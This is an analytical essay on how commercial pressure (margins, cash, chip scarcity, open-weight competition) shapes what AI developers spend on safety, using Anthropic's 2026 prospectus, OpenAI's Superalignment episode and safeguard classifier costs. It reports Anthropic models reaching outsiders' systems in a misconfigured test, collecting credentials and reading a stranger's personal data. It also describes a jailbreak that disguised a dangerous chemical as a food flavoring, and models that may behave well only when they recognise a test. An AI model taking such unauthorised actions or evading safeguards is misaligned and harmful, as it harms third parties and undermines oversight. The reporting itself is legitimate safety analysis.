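# How commercial pressure affects what AI developers spend on safety

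## What AI developers spend on safety and what it costs them

Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, train large AI models and sell access to them. They also pay for work meant to keep those models from doing serious harm. Researchers study how the models behave, testers try to get dangerous answers from them, and filters block some requests. This work uses revenue and computing power that a developer also needs to build its next product and keep up with its rivals. How much it is willing to spend on safety therefore depends partly on its profit margins, how easily customers can switch to something cheaper, and how much it values its reputation.

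At its simplest, a developer chooses whether to put the next dollar, the next hour on a chip or the next week before a launch into safety or into the product. Safety investment means whatever a developer gives up (money, computing power, staff time, sales or an earlier launch) to make its models less likely to cause serious harm. The definition is deliberately broad, because a company that delays a launch by a month may give up far more than one that hires fifty researchers, even though only the hiring is recorded as an expense.

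### Margins

Gross margin and operating margin show how much room a company has for safety spending. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI developer is mostly inference (running a trained model to answer requests). Operating margin is the share left after all operating costs, including research, training and salaries. A developer that takes in $100, spends $60 on inference and $50 on everything else has a gross margin of 40% and an operating margin of minus 10%.

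Anthropic's financial figures are unusually good to work with because the company had to disclose them before its stock market listing in November 2026. Its prospectus for investors, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), became public on October 26. From it, The Indian Express (2026) reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first six months of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion, or 55% of revenue, and everything else cost roughly 49%. That left an operating loss of $693 million, an operating margin of about minus 4%. Another $163 million of safety spending would have lowered the margin by one percentage point, to about minus 5%.

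The 55% seems to include computing for training new models as well as inference, so subtracting it from 100 doesn't give the gross margin. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. With revenue of $4.5 billion, the inference spending gave a gross margin of 40%. The two computing figures add up to $6.8 billion, close to the $7.33 billion for all computing and infrastructure in 2025 that later appeared in a draft of the prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. For the first half of 2026, the 55% therefore gives only a rough floor for the gross margin, which would have been 45% if all the computing had gone to serving customers and there were no other direct costs.

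Headlines focused on a different figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through financial instruments that their holders can convert into shares, and as the company's estimated value rose, so did the value of what it owed those holders. If an investor pays $100 for a note that converts into shares, and those shares come to be worth $300, the company books a loss of $200 even though it has paid out no cash. The $72.4 billion was therefore not money that Anthropic could have spent on safety research or anything else. The blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company profitable because its cash flow for the half-year was plus $3.9 billion. It also gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. "Adjusted" margins usually leave out some real costs, so the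 11% and the minus 4% may not be comparable. Either way, Anthropic was running near break-even in 2026 and had about $131 billion in hand by Mowshowitz's count, so it had not run out of money for safety.

### Four ways of paying

Some safety spending is a fixed cost. A developer pays for the research or testing once per project or per model, however many customers it has. This spending is counted under research and development, together with everything else in that category. It can be cheap. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Claude ran a safety research project from start to finish. They worked for a combined 800 hours, used about $18,000 of computing, and closed 97% of the performance gap set by the task, compared with 23% for two human researchers in a week.

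The price of computing can understate the cost of larger safety experiments. Anthropic told investors that demand for advanced AI would probably be limited "principally by the availability of compute", and that safety research competes with model development for finite computing, money and skilled researchers. If customers are waiting for capacity, an hour of chip time spent on safety costs the developer the revenue that hour would have earned. Epoch AI estimates that each dollar spent on inference in 2025 brought in an average of about $1.67 in revenue. The next dollar might bring in less, but the estimate suggests that a big safety experiment costs a developer short of chips well over the price of the computing.

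A second kind of cost recurs with every request. The usual example is a safeguard classifier, a smaller model that checks what users ask and what the main model answers, and blocks dangerous exchanges. Running the classifier is part of the cost of serving customers, so it reduces gross margin. Anthropic also checks its own AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by operating computers. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that the company ran about 30,000 research and engineering agents at any one time in August 2026 and screened every action before the agent took it. The screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. This work is much like what a safeguard classifier does, but because the agents do research, the cost of monitoring them presumably counts as research and development.

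Developers also lose revenue when they turn down sales. Anthropic does not sell to companies based in China, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, included that choice in a list of costly decisions during a public exchange covered in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Company accounts do not record sales that never happened, so outsiders cannot tell how much revenue a developer has given up.

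Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion, based on its first-half revenue and Mowshowitz's third-quarter figure. Anthropic collected this money because it continues to charge such customers while it investigates them. If it enforced its rules faster, it would lose some of these sales. It is unclear how much of that loss would count as safety investment, since a customer can break commercial terms without endangering anybody.

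Of the costs of safety, delay is the hardest to see in a company's accounts. Anthropic postponed the initial training of a new, advanced model by more than a month to strengthen its protections against theft. In such a case, revenue arrives later or goes to a competitor, while the company has to keep paying its bills. Around 80% of its long-term computing commitments either cannot be canceled or must be paid whether or not it uses the capacity. The draft prospectus also links revenue directly to new models and describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as necessary to stay competitive.

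A rough calculation shows how much revenue a month's delay could forgo. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, or about 13% a month. If all of that growth had come from new models, and a month's delay had shifted the whole curve back by a month, revenue would have been about 12% lower for as long as the lag lasted. At third-quarter levels, that is about $650 million a month. The assumption about growth is surely too strong, because existing models also attract new customers. But even 25% of one month's shortfall would pay for the computing in the $18,000 experiment about 9,000 times over.

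### Work that pays for itself

Skipping safety work can also cost a developer money. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the prospectus's warning that problems found after release could force the company to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". Testing that catches these problems before release may save more than it costs. Some safety work also improves the product. If it improves the product enough to pay for itself, it is self-funding, and a developer interested only in profit would still do it.

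Amodei has argued that safety and commercial interests largely overlap. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarises his argument that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that those same qualities are necessary to avoid disaster. This is clearly at least partly right, since a bank does not want a model that ignores its instructions. But the argument applies only to harms that a customer would notice and mind, and Anthropic's own draft prospectus more cautiously describes the returns on its safety investments as unclear.

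Training a model to follow instructions probably pays for itself for the most part, because customers want a model that does what they ask, but training it to respect people other than the customer may not, even though both can be part of the same training run. In cybersecurity exercises that Anthropic described to investors, a testing environment run by another company allowed internet access by mistake, although the instructions prohibited it, and four Anthropic models got into real systems belonging to outsiders. In one instance, an early model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read the personal information of someone who was not a customer. Anthropic attributed the incidents to the misconfigured environment and found no evidence that the models had deliberately evaded oversight. A business whose agent finishes a job by going through a stranger's server may be satisfied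 with the service, at least until the stranger finds out. Better obedience also makes a model more useful to someone whose instructions are malicious.

Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer, is harder to classify. Customers benefit if it helps engineers find out why a model fails. But if it shows that a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the benefit goes largely to the public, and the developer may gain nothing and have to delay a launch. Nobody knows in advance which kind of result a project will produce, so a profit-minded developer would value the research less, both because of that uncertainty and because the results take time.

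Tests for weapons-related knowledge, such as whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, bring the developer little commercial benefit. They protect the people the weapon would have killed, but they don't improve the product for an ordinary business customer, and they make it worse for a biologist when the resulting filters block legitimate questions. The tests can still help the developer avoid lawsuits, scandals or new laws, but that is a benefit only to the extent that the developer expects to be caught out without them. Amodei counted aggressive filtering of biology content among the choices that had cost Anthropic. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices Amodei listed came at substantial cost, but thinks that other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

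A single project therefore often includes both safety work that is profitable for the developer and safety work that mainly benefits others. Suppose the first $10 million that a developer spends on making its model more reliable brings in $30 million of extra sales. The next $10 million brings in only $4 million, but spares people outside the company $50 million of damage. A developer that considers only its own returns stops after the first $10 million. It can truthfully claim that safety is good for business, even though it hasn't done the work that was worth most to everyone else.

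### Looking for the safety budget

Nobody can look up an AI developer's safety budget, because company accounts sort spending by what was bought, such as chips or labour, rather than by purpose. Epoch AI's comparison of Anthropic with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, shows the kind of detail that is available. It breaks down Z.ai's expenses of $312 million for the first half of 2025 into $183 million for research computing, $9 million for inference, $72 million for staff and $48 million for other costs. Both Chinese companies had published detailed financial documents for their January 2026 listings, but the breakdown has no safety category for any of the three developers. Anthropic's draft prospectus has about 80 pages on risk factors, out of 261 pages of main text, but includes no figure for the company's spending on safety research.

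OpenAI made the best-known advance commitment of a specific amount to safety. In July 2023 it announced Superalignment, a team that would work out how people could control AI systems more intelligent than themselves, and promised it "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune article based on half a dozen anonymous sources, reported that the team never received anything close to the promised share.

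The wording was vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. The phrase "to date" also limited the promise to the chips OpenAI had secured by the summer of 2023. If those chips could supply 100 units of computing over the four years, the pledge came to 20 units. If OpenAI then bought enough chips to use 1,000 units over the same period, it could have met the pledge as worded with 2% of its computing.

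By these accounts, the team received far less computing power than the 20% commitment required, even on readings generous to OpenAI. The team drew on an ordinary budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between reviews. It published research, including a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but its more ambitious ideas stalled. Leike wrote on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources told Kahn that the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, replied publicly to Leike that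 OpenAI needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The sources had reason to be both aggrieved and afraid, and nobody outside OpenAI has audited the figures. The dispute could take this form only because OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, proposed that developers report how they allocate their computing, and its figures for Anthropic appear to be the nearest thing to a published safety budget. In a sample week, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI agents. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the week as July 13 to 20 and lists alignment (getting a model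 to act as people intend), interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety work. Anthropic counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally, so it called its figures conservative.

Anthropic pointed out that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, so the 6% probably understates the share of people and attention that safety research gets. The 6% also covers only research computing, which excludes any classifiers that run on customers' requests. If the July week was typical of the first half of 2026, and if all $8.95 billion of computing and infrastructure had gone on research, safety research would have used about $540 million of it, or 3% of revenue. The true figure must be lower, since a good part of that computing served customers.

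A different definition would also change the share. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job on their chips, sort the jobs into categories and have an independent auditor check the result. Safeguard classifiers would have their own category, separate from safety research. Any work that improves capabilities at all would count as capability work, even if it also improves safety. A project that helped safety a great deal and the product a little could count as safety under Anthropic's rule but would not under theirs, so the safety share for the same week in July might well have been below 6%.

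They are strict because they want to slow AI development down, and a company facing a cap on capability work would be tempted to relabel it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, share this aim and say that wrongly counting safety work as capability work is more acceptable than the reverse. But that mistake is serious for anyone measuring how much a developer invests in safety, because it excludes work that serves both safety and capability, which is also the work a company under commercial pressure is most likely to keep paying for. Even with well-defined categories, an audited log of chip use would still miss the salaries, the customers turned away and the month's delay.

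## How thin margins put pressure on safety spending

Safeguard classifiers are one of the few safety measures with a published cost. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons are "close to 5% of total inference costs" for some of its models. He added that they "cut into our margins" but that Anthropic uses them because it thinks this is right. He noted that nothing required companies to keep such classifiers, and worried that some would eventually remove them to save money.

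Removing a safety classifier is more tempting when gross margins are thin, because the saving is larger relative to profit. A developer with $100 of revenue and a gross margin of 40% spends $60 on inference. If a classifier accounts for 5% of that spending, it costs $3 and reduces gross profit from $43 to $40, a loss of 3 percentage points of margin and 7% of gross profit. At a gross margin of 10%, the developer spends $90 on inference, and the classifier costs $4.50, or 31% of the $14.50 gross profit it would have earned without the classifier.

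More generally, let g be the gross margin with the safeguard running and c the safeguard's share of inference cost. If inference is the only direct cost of serving customers, then:

margin lost = c(1 − g)

share of gross profit lost = c(1 − g) / (g + c(1 − g))

When margins are low, inference takes up more of each dollar of revenue, so 5% of inference spending is a larger sum, and there is less profit to cover it.

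Anthropic has been near both ends of this range. The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* reported, citing The Information, that the company's gross margin was minus 94% in 2024 and that it projected a margin of up to 77% for 2028. Anthropic passed that projection two years early. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, it kept 12% of its revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2025 and 85% in the first half of 2026. Revenue grew 14-fold between those periods, while the cost of serving customers rose from $1.02 billion to $2.38 billion. The rough floor of 45% was far too low because most of the chips were used for research.

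| Gross margin | Where the figure comes from | Margin lost to a 5% safeguard | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Illustration only | 4.5 points | 31% |
| 12% | Anthropic, first half of 2025 (Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus) | 4.4 points | 27% |
| 40% | Anthropic, all of 2025 (Epoch AI's estimate) | 3.0 points | 7% |
| 77% | Anthropic's projection for 2028 | 1.2 points | 1.5% |
| 85% | Anthropic, first half of 2026 (Tom's Hardware, from the prospectus) | 0.75 points | 0.9% |

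The table applies Amodei's 5% figure to every row, although he gave it only for some models and Anthropic has run these classifiers only since mid-2025.

The 85% margin leaves out the cost of free users, which Tom's Hardware puts at up to $640 million for the half-year, and it falls to 66% after marketing and the fees Anthropic pays to partners who resell its models. It also leaves out training. OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* points out that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of third-quarter revenue, so Anthropic has to keep paying for new models to maintain its sales. If half of all research and development were counted as a cost of serving customers, an arbitrary share OnlyCFO chose as an illustration, the margin would fall to about 55.5%. Even then, the classifier would take only about 1.3% of the profit, at a cost of about 75 cents per $100 of revenue.

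A developer's margin on particular customers can also be thinner than its average. Before the prospectus came out, Rolfes guessed in an analyst note for the data company PitchBook (*Anthropic*, 2026) that customers who buy access in bulk might bring a margin of only 15% to 25%. His guess was probably too low, because he started from an overall margin of 44% that was calculated by counting all computing as a cost of serving customers. But if a developer did earn 20% on its largest accounts, a 5% safeguard would reduce the profit on them by a sixth.

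### What classifiers cost now

Classifiers have become much cheaper since Anthropic first described them. The first generation added 23.7% to computing costs, or 19% of the total as Amodei counts it, and cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden answers) from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later design, in which a single classifier reads both sides of the exchange. The first system judged questions and answers separately, so attackers could hide a request by calling a chemical a "food flavoring" and getting an answer that looked harmless without the question. The single classifier more than halved the number of successful attacks but added 50% to computing costs.

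Most of that computing went on checking harmless conversations, so Anthropic added a probe, a very simple classifier, to screen them first. The probe reads the internal numerical states that Claude produces as it writes and looks for signs of harmful content. Only the conversations it flags go on to the larger classifier. Because the probe reuses work that the model has already done, it adds almost nothing to inference costs. Anthropic had earlier found that using one of its small models to check a larger model's traffic raised those costs by about 25%.

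The combined system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's 2025 models. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on the system, reports a 40-fold saving over the classifier that read every exchange in full. The new system refused only 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real traffic, an 87% drop from the original system. Amodei did not name the models behind his 5% figure, so it is unclear whether it refers to this system or an older one.

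These differences matter a great deal to a company with thin margins. A developer that earns $10 of gross profit on $100 of revenue would instead lose about $11 if it added the first-generation classifier, which would raise its $90 of costs by 23.7%, or about $21. The newest version would cost it 90 cents. On the same revenue, a developer with a margin of 85% would pay about $3.60 for the old system and 15 cents for the new one. Pressure on margins can therefore lead a developer to look for a cheaper safeguard instead of switching off the one it has, and in this case the cheaper system also resisted attacks better.

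That won't always happen. *Exstill* (2026), a technical paper that reviews how developers screen their traffic, describes how OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which exchanges its more careful Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes runs the examination separately so that users don't have to wait. A check that finishes after the answer has gone out can get an account closed, but it can't stop the user from receiving the answer. New risks also bring new costs, and the 1% covers only one safeguard against one family of dangers. For GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, OpenAI monitors every request in which the model uses tools for signs that it is acting against people's intentions, and says this has a significant computing cost.

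A high-margin developer can easily afford a classifier, but it gives up far more gross profit than a low-margin developer when it refuses a sale or delays a launch by a month. Turning away a $100 customer loses $85 of gross profit at a gross margin of 85%, compared with $12 at a margin of 12%.

### Short of margin, cash or chips

Margins alone don't show whether a company has cash or chips to spare. For much of 2026, Anthropic had high margins and plenty of cash but not enough chips to meet demand. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* reports that Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. It had about $131 billion when it filed its prospectus, and Sacra, a research firm, estimates that Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year.

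The margin formula understates what safety costs a company in that position, because it leaves out the sales that the same chips could have brought in. If classifiers had used 5% of the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026, they would have cost $119 million. The rest of that spending earned about $7.20 of revenue per dollar, so at the same rate the classifiers' share could have brought in about $860 million more. This is an upper estimate, since the next customer may pay less than the average one and the newer classifiers use far less than 5%. Still, a safeguard that looks trivial in the accounts can look expensive to the person allocating chips, who also has to consider the lost sales.

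A shortage of chips can also reduce margins. According to Sacra, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing at higher prices in the third quarter, and its revenue per dollar of computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72. Anthropic blamed the expensive computing for most of the decline in its margin.

Thin margins put the most pressure on safety work that a developer pays for with every request, such as classifiers, agent monitoring and human review of suspicious accounts. Cutting this work immediately raises the profit on each sale, whereas dismissing a research team saves a fixed sum that matters less as sales grow.

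A company that is running out of cash looks for bills it can stop paying this month without losing customers. Research with distant or uncertain results is an obvious target, as are outside testers and new hires. When chips are scarce, large experiments are cut first, as OpenAI's Superalignment team found when managers kept refusing its requests for more. When people and time are scarce, testing before a launch is the most likely to be cut, because it comes at the end of the schedule, when customers are waiting and each extra day of testing delays the launch.

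Anthropic's financial position could change quickly. Tom's Hardware estimates that the company's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, so $131 billion would cover roughly 15 months. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could run short of cash while having more chips than its customers needed. It must pay for most of that capacity even if it goes unused, so a large safety experiment would then add almost nothing to its computing costs. But researchers' salaries would be easier to cut than spending on chips.

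### Evidence from airlines and workplaces

Without published safety budgets, outsiders can't check directly whether AI developers cut safety work when their margins fall. Researchers know more about older industries, where companies have to report accidents and injuries.

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. Rose compared each airline's operating margin in one year with its accidents in the next, so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. She controlled for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights, the harsh conditions in Alaska and changes in the industry from year to year. A 7.6 percentage point higher operating margin was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that meant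 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

The main estimate is fairly uncertain and would narrowly fail the usual 5% test of statistical significance. It becomes larger and more precise when Rose compares each airline only with itself in other years. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, because it makes it hard to attribute the result to some airlines having managers who were better at both profit and safety. But the effect was concentrated among smaller airlines. For the largest carriers, she found no clear link between profits and accidents, and in separate data on less serious incidents from 1981 to 1986, more profitable large carriers reported more incidents.

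Other airline studies at least partly disagree with Rose's. Several earlier ones, including Golbe's from 1986, had found little correlation between airlines' finances and their accidents. Rose blamed small samples, which make it hard to detect an effect on something as rare as a plane crash. Madsen's later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*). For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. This suggests that the risk is highest when a company is close to its target and a small saving might get it there. If the same is true of AI developers, their safety spending could be at more risk when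 they are just short of a target than when they are far below it.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) looks at debt and cash instead of profit margins. It matches injury records from individual American workplaces with the accounts of the listed companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between companies), injuries the following year were 5.6% higher than the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day rose by 6.5%. Injuries had no such relation to debt in later years, which makes it less likely that the injuries were causing the debt.

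Cohn and Wardlaw's results for cash were weaker at first. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the relation disappeared when they compared each workplace with itself over time. They then studied three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the start of the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Together, the results suggest that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow reduces injuries by about 8% to 12%. They can't rule out some hidden difference between the groups, but it would have to produce the same pattern in three separate events.

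Some evidence here also points the other way. Filer and Golbe found in 2003 that companies with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw acknowledge this finding but object that the sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule. The second objection also applies to AI, because a developer could weaken its testing considerably and still keep every written promise.

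The reason Cohn and Wardlaw give for these cuts applies well to AI developers. Spending on safety pays off slowly, and serious accidents are rare, so a manager who needs money now can stop spending and see no harm for years. The companies in their study didn't generally track safety spending either. The size of the effect may differ, though. Injuries lower a factory's productivity and can force it to pay higher wages, and a crash frightens an airline's own passengers. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, which would make safety easier to cut than it is at an airline.

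The large airlines' safety didn't depend on their profits, but the same may not be true of the leading AI developers. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may have inspected the large airlines more closely, or that they may simply have found it easier to raise money. The leading AI developers can certainly raise money, but no regulator inspects them as closely as the FAA inspects an airline. And while an airline can use the profits from a good year to buy newer and safer planes, an AI developer can use them to train a more capable model, which may need much more protection than the last one.

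### Whether only profit-maximisers survive

Some critics of the industry think that a developer's margin makes little difference to its safety spending, because only companies that maximise profit can stay at the frontier. Training the best models costs more than a young developer earns, so the developer depends on money from investors and chip suppliers. These backers seek the highest return, and if a developer keeps giving up profit for safety, they can finance a rival instead. The rival then trains the better model and draws away customers and researchers. Even a founder who cares deeply about safety must therefore either act like a profit-maximiser or eventually stop building frontier models.

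Anthropic's finances fit this argument in some respects. Over 80% of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so it would soon be in trouble if it fell half a year behind. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. Anthropic can't meet these commitments without enormous growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate the work of building better AI.

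But a developer only has to raise enough money to train the next model, which may be much less than the most it could raise. Suppose two developers start with equal revenue, and one doubles it every year while the other spends more on safety and grows by 90% a year. After five years, the more careful company still has 77% of the other's revenue. If training a frontier model takes all the money the larger company can raise, the careful one drops out. If it takes half, both can continue, and the careful one can choose how to spend what it has left. The argument is strongest when the cost of staying at the frontier rises as fast as the leaders' income, as Anthropic roughly assumes in its computing contracts.

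High profits make it easier to resist this pressure. A company with Anthropic's margin can run a 1% classifier without any investor caring, and it depends less on outside money. Anthropic stayed at the frontier in 2026 even though it refused to sell to companies based in China and postponed a training run. Low profits don't seem to rule out safety spending, as long as investors are patient. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion. OpenAI still took on the monitoring of Astra the following year.

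The critics could still be right. Profits give a developer the means to pay for safety, but it can spend them on the next model instead, and the large airlines in Rose's study didn't become safer when they earned more. Most of the costs in these examples were also small enough, or did enough to prevent scandal, that a company interested only in profit might have accepted them. The evidence would be stronger if a developer had borne a large and clearly unprofitable safety cost for several years while its rivals did not, but the published accounts describe nothing close to that.

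Amodei worries about a smaller sum, the cost of classifiers. He thinks they could become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company saves money by removing them whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if everyone kept them. At Anthropic's margin in early 2026, removing a classifier that made up 5% of inference costs would have raised gross profit by less than 1%, too little to justify risking a scandal. At a margin of 10%, it would raise gross profit by 45%, from $10 to $14.50 on every $100 of sales. The first company to remove its classifiers is therefore likely to be one with low prices, such as one of the many firms offering access to the same open-weight model. Attackers could then use that company's service to avoid the classifiers that richer developers still pay for.

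## Cheaper substitutes and how developers set themselves apart

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run the models. Many firms sell access to the same model at close to their cost of running it, so the model resembles a generic medicine. When the patent on a branded drug expires, other manufacturers can sell the same compound without having paid to discover it, and many buyers choose the cheapest version. A generic substitute here means a cheaper product that does nearly the same job and that people buy without caring who made it.

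The comparison fails in an important way because a manufacturer must show a regulator that a generic drug is equivalent to the original before selling it, and open-weight models face no such requirement. An open-weight model may match a closed model (one that only its developer and licensed partners can run) at writing code but fall well short at something else, and buyers find out by trying it. It may also be easier to misuse, but buyers have much less reason to test for that.

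### The ceiling on price

A developer can't charge more than the substitute's price plus whatever buyers will pay for the difference. This also limits its price premium, the amount by which its price exceeds its cost of supplying the product at the promised quality:

price premium ≤ substitute's price + value of the difference − cost

Suppose an open-weight model does a job for $1, and buyers would pay up to $4 more for a closed model that does it better. The closed model's developer can charge at most $5. If the job costs the developer $2, including safeguards, its margin is at most $3, which has to cover research and training the next model. Then a better open-weight model comes out, also at $1, and buyers will pay only $1.50 extra for the closed one. The developer can now charge at most $2.50, which leaves a margin of at most 50 cents. If safeguards make up 10 cents of the cost, removing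 them would have raised the margin by about 3% before the new model came out, but would raise it by 20% now.

Substitutes are cheap because many firms sell the same ones. In 2025, 16 companies offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft offered GPT-5 (Nagle and Yue, 2025, *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*). These hosts pay for chips but not for training the model. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 90 companies were selling access to models by December 2025, up from 27 about a year earlier. Open-weight models were almost 90% cheaper than closed ones with the same score on a general index of capability.

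Closed developers have responded with price cuts. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a word. In June 2026 OpenAI launched a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, at $6 per million output tokens, and five weeks later it cut the price to $1.20. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, notes that Luna at its old price would have done worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro on OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task. The larger GPT-5.6 Sol faced less direct competition, and its price fell only from $30 to $20. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives $20 as Sol's list price in late September.

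This is roughly what economists would expect when buyers differ in how much they need the best model. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* describes a pricing model in which buyers with simple needs move to the open-weight model, buyers with demanding needs stay with the closed developer, and the closed developer lowers its prices for those in between. In *Edition 15* of his industry newsletter, Patience (2026) argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Price cuts alone don't prove that premiums are shrinking, though, because the cost of running a model of a given quality has been falling too.

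### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It measures the lag on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so open-weight developers don't seem to be catching up.

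The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, as of October 2026, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The average may also understate the lag. *how far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it cautions that people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosts, and a host that runs a model badly would make the gap look larger than it is.

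Open-weight models can be only a few months behind closed ones and still be much less capable. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026 on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another combined score. A closed model had reached that level only 3.4 months earlier, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 already scored 60. Semafor's *AI price war begins* reports that Fable costs roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4. That price is worth paying only for customers who need the extra ability, and they have no substitute for Fable.

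For a particular job, a cheaper model can perform as well as the best closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compares models on 50 cybersecurity tasks and reports that GLM-5.3-flash matched the strongest closed models for less than a tenth of their cost, provided it had enough turns to finish. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between the leaders mean little. Still, a company that needs only this job done would have little reason to pay ten times as much for a closed model that is better at other things.

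A four-month lead over open-weight models gives a closed developer little time to earn back the cost of a model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from models less than six months old, so much of what it sells is either ahead of every open-weight model or has only recently lost its lead. The short lead makes delay more expensive, because a month of extra safety testing uses up a quarter of it if open-weight developers don't slow down too.

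The cost is lower if open-weight developers depend on distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers, because they can't start copying a model until it is released. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, writes that if the claims about distillation are true, open-weight models are largely "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that distillation has become harder, since much of a model's skill at long tasks now comes from training environments that a developer can easily keep hidden.

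### What buyers have paid for closed models

The best evidence on how buyers choose comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models through a single connection. Nagle and Yue collected its daily prices and usage from May to September 2025 and matched them with the models' test scores. Closed models handled about 80% of tokens and took about 96% of revenue, although they cost about six times as much as open-weight models. On a test of graduate-level science questions, the open-weight models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones.

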